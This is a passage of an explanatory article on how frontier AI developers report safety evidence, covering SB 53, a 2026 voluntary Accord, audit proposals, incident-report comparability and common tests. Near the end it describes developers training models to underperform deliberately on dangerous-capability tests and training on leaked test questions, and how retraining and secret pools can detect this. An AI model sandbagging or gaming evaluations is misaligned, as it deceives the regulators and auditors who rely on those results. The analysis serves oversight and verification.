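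Auditors who start on time will therefore begin a month before the minimum standards are due. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that calls them "minimum internal standards", so they may also differ between companies. Under the Accord, auditors assess whether controls are "operating as intended", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), so, as in Illinois, a company with modest aims for its controls will find it easier to pass.

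The Accord also doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor or what makes one independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two companies could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls it is now checking, or agree on a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the Accord does leave these terms undefined.

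The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the pact allows the measures to be made law later. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The signatories or the board could still agree on a common audit format.

### How regulators use reports

California and the EU both decide which models their rules cover by the amount of computing used in training, though the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of California's. A Michigan bill would instead cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. Officials can measure computing and spending the same way for every company, but both are poor measures of danger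 because a new model can be more capable than an older one that took more computing to train.

A threshold based on capability would be closer to what regulators care about, but it only works if developers all run the same test under the same conditions. Suppose a law requires extra safeguards for any model that solves more than half the tasks on a hacking benchmark, and a model solves 45 per cent with an hour per task and 60 per cent with a day. A developer that runs the test itself can stay below the threshold by choosing the one-hour limit.

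Regulators also look for outliers, companies whose results differ sharply from everyone else's. Incident reports seem ideal for this, but the number of reports depends on how well a company monitors its models. Suppose that company A's models cause one serious incident for every 10 million hours of use, and company B's cause one for every 20 million. A notices 20 per cent of its incidents and B notices 80 per cent. For 100 million hours of use each, the reported numbers are

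A: 10 × 0.2 = 2

B: 5 × 0.8 = 4

Developer B appears twice as dangerous, although its models cause half as many incidents. To correct for this, officials would need to know how much people use each model and how good the monitoring is. California requires incident reports to include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use.

Even when the numbers aren't comparable, officials can ask a company why it left out a test that its rivals report.

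To check a specific claim, a regulator can repeat the test. If a developer's model refuses 99 per cent of dangerous requests, as reported, it should fail about 2 times in 200. If the regulator finds 10 failures, chance is an unlikely explanation, because such a model would fail 10 or more times in only about one in 25,000 such tests. The calculation assumes independent attempts, the same version of the model and requests drawn from the same pool. If the regulator wrote harder requests, the result wouldn't contradict the developer's claim.

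Officials can also compare what a company publishes with what it keeps private, as METR did with the two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. SB 53 helps by requiring a developer that redacts a report to describe what it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and to keep the unredacted information for five years.

A misleading report can also break the law. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can take action against companies that deceive consumers, which its established policy defines as misleading reasonable people about something that affects their choices. CBS News (2026) reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency was investigating possible violations of consumer protection law and had reportedly asked for documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October, the agency demanded testimony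 from Anthropic executives, according to Axios (2026) in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The investigation doesn't establish that either company deceived anyone.

The FTC would need comparable reports more for some claims than for others. If a company says it tested a model for biological risks before release, investigators can check its records. To check a claim that the model is harder to jailbreak than its rivals, they also have to find out whether the company attacked all the models in the same way. A company could mislead customers with accurate numbers if it compared its finished product with rivals' models that were tested without their classifiers.

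SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Companies can most easily avoid trouble under either rule by being vague, since nobody can prove that a phrase like "industry-leading safeguards" is false. A required format would make this harder. If a developer had to report its refusal rate on a named test, with a stated number of attempts, others could check the result.

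### Trust but verify

California's SB 53 follows an approach called "trust but verify", which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) set out before the law passed. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence for them, and public bodies verify the companies' claims. In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting this approach into practice, with Scott Singer as lead writer.

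Singer and colleagues argue that lawmakers who act too early may lock in policies that don't work, but that waiting may leave society exposed to serious risks. A disclosure law eases this dilemma by producing evidence for later decisions. On this view, SB 53 succeeds if officials learn something from the reports, even if the reports don't make any model safer by themselves.

Singer and colleagues highlight decisions including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed safety frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. They also want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

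Common answers to these questions would help readers find the same kinds of facts in every company's documents. They would help less with comparing scores, because under "trust but verify" companies still design their own tests. Verification could make the scores comparable if the same public body repeated the same tests on each company's model.

Several contributors to the study have a stake in the approach. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the working group behind the 2025 report and has since joined Anthropic. Michael Chen now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports. They know the subject well, but the study is not an outsider's assessment of SB 53.

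### A proposal for auditing whole companies

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that public reports can't provide enough assurance, because many important details are confidential and take expertise to interpret. They propose giving independent auditors secure access to a company's private information so they can check its safety claims, much as financial auditors check its accounts. The auditors would examine the company as a whole, including how it uses models internally and how it makes safety decisions, because a test of one model can miss risks that arise elsewhere.

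To show how much confidence an audit deserves, they define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditors can do | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Match the best of current practice, relying heavily on information from the company | Baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | See more private information, rely less on the company's statements and look at the company more broadly | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
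| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | Take less for granted; at AAL-4, rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible, so research and pilots first |

Stating one of these levels with each audit result would tell readers how closely the auditor examined the company, which the Accord leaves unclear. Without a stated level, two companies could both announce that an auditor found no serious problems, even if one auditor interviewed staff and inspected internal records while the other read documents that the company had selected.

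Brundage and colleagues also propose a standard audit report that gives the scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The company's board, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version. Auditors would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse when those conditions changed. For example, a finding about jailbreak resistance would lapse if the developer replaced its classifiers.

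Auditors choose their own methods, so two audits at the same level could use different tests. Readers can use the level to judge how far to trust each conclusion, but the conclusions aren't scores on a common scale.

Auditors might also compete for clients by being lenient, because companies usually pay for their own audits. Brundage and colleagues suggest mandatory disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of US public companies.

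The paper has more than 40 authors, not all of whom endorse every claim. Some work for organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and might get more work if governments adopted the proposal. Conrad Stosz of the research organisation Transluce and the policy expert Dean Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, contributed to both the proposal and the Carnegie study, so the two aren't fully independent.

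### Objections to a standard format

Lawmakers can keep a standard format from going out of date by specifying which facts a company must report about any test and letting an expert body choose the tests. Leading models have already saturated several of the tests in recent system cards, so a law that named those tests would have companies reporting near-perfect scores for years. An expert body could revise the tests every year and run a few older models on each new version, so that readers could still follow progress. SB 53 already treats its definitions in a similar way, requiring a state department to recommend updates to them every year from January 2027.

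Developers may also train their models to do well on the required tests. If every model always faces the same 100 questions and a developer gets hold of them, the model can score 100 per cent without having become any more capable. A large secret pool reduces the damage. Say that testers draw 100 questions at random from a pool of 1,000, that a developer has seen 100 questions from an earlier round, and that its model can solve 40 per cent of unfamiliar ones. Even if the model gets every familiar question right, its expected score is only

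0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 40 = 46 per cent

instead of 40. The advantage grows if the developer sees more questions, so testers have to keep adding new ones.

A developer would normally want a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities, or on one that could put its model over a regulatory threshold, so it may be tempted to train the model to fail. Secret questions help less here, because a model can learn to perform badly on a whole subject. Testers would need deeper access, for example to retrain the model and see whether the missing ability comes back. This is a good reason to combine common tests with audits.

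Detailed reports can also help attackers, since a full account of how testers got a model to write an exploit is close to a set of instructions. The usual response, which both California and the EU use, is to have the company send the details to officials confidentially and publish only a summary. The public must then trust the officials' judgment, and a state office that holds several companies' secrets becomes an attractive target for hackers. SB 53 therefore restricts access to the internal-use reports to staff who need them.

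Even a public summary can be useful if every company has to include the same items. For a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons, each company could publish the model version, the number of attempts, whether the safeguards were on, and how the score compared with human experts' scores, none of which would help someone make a weapon.

The last objection is that large companies may shape the rules to suit themselves. The Accord's signatories are to develop its standards together, and SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", which the same companies largely define. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, while trade groups warned about its effects on open-source work, according to Particle News. A format that gives credit for monitoring accounts, for instance, would favor companies that run their own services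 over developers that release their models for download and so have no accounts to monitor.

Audit costs also weigh more heavily on smaller companies. A $2 million audit would take 0.4 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year, but 4 per cent for one that earns $50 million. SB 53 partly addresses this by limiting its heavier duties to large developers. Desai likewise wants requirements to match the risks, so that smaller firms can afford to take part.

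A small set of common tests would answer several of these objections. A public body could run and pay for perhaps one test each of cyber capability, biological capability and jailbreak resistance on every frontier model, using the same tools and time limits. Small developers would have no extra testing costs, and no developer could choose settings that favored its own model.

The US government already has some of the access it would need. In May, the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The department's testing body, CAISI, has since examined GPT-5.6 and the safeguards on Fable 5. The government wouldn't need an agreement to test models that anyone can download.

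The choice of tests would remain open to lobbying, so researchers and smaller developers should have a say in it. Companies would also have to keep running and publishing their own tests, because three core tests would miss any danger nobody had thought to include.
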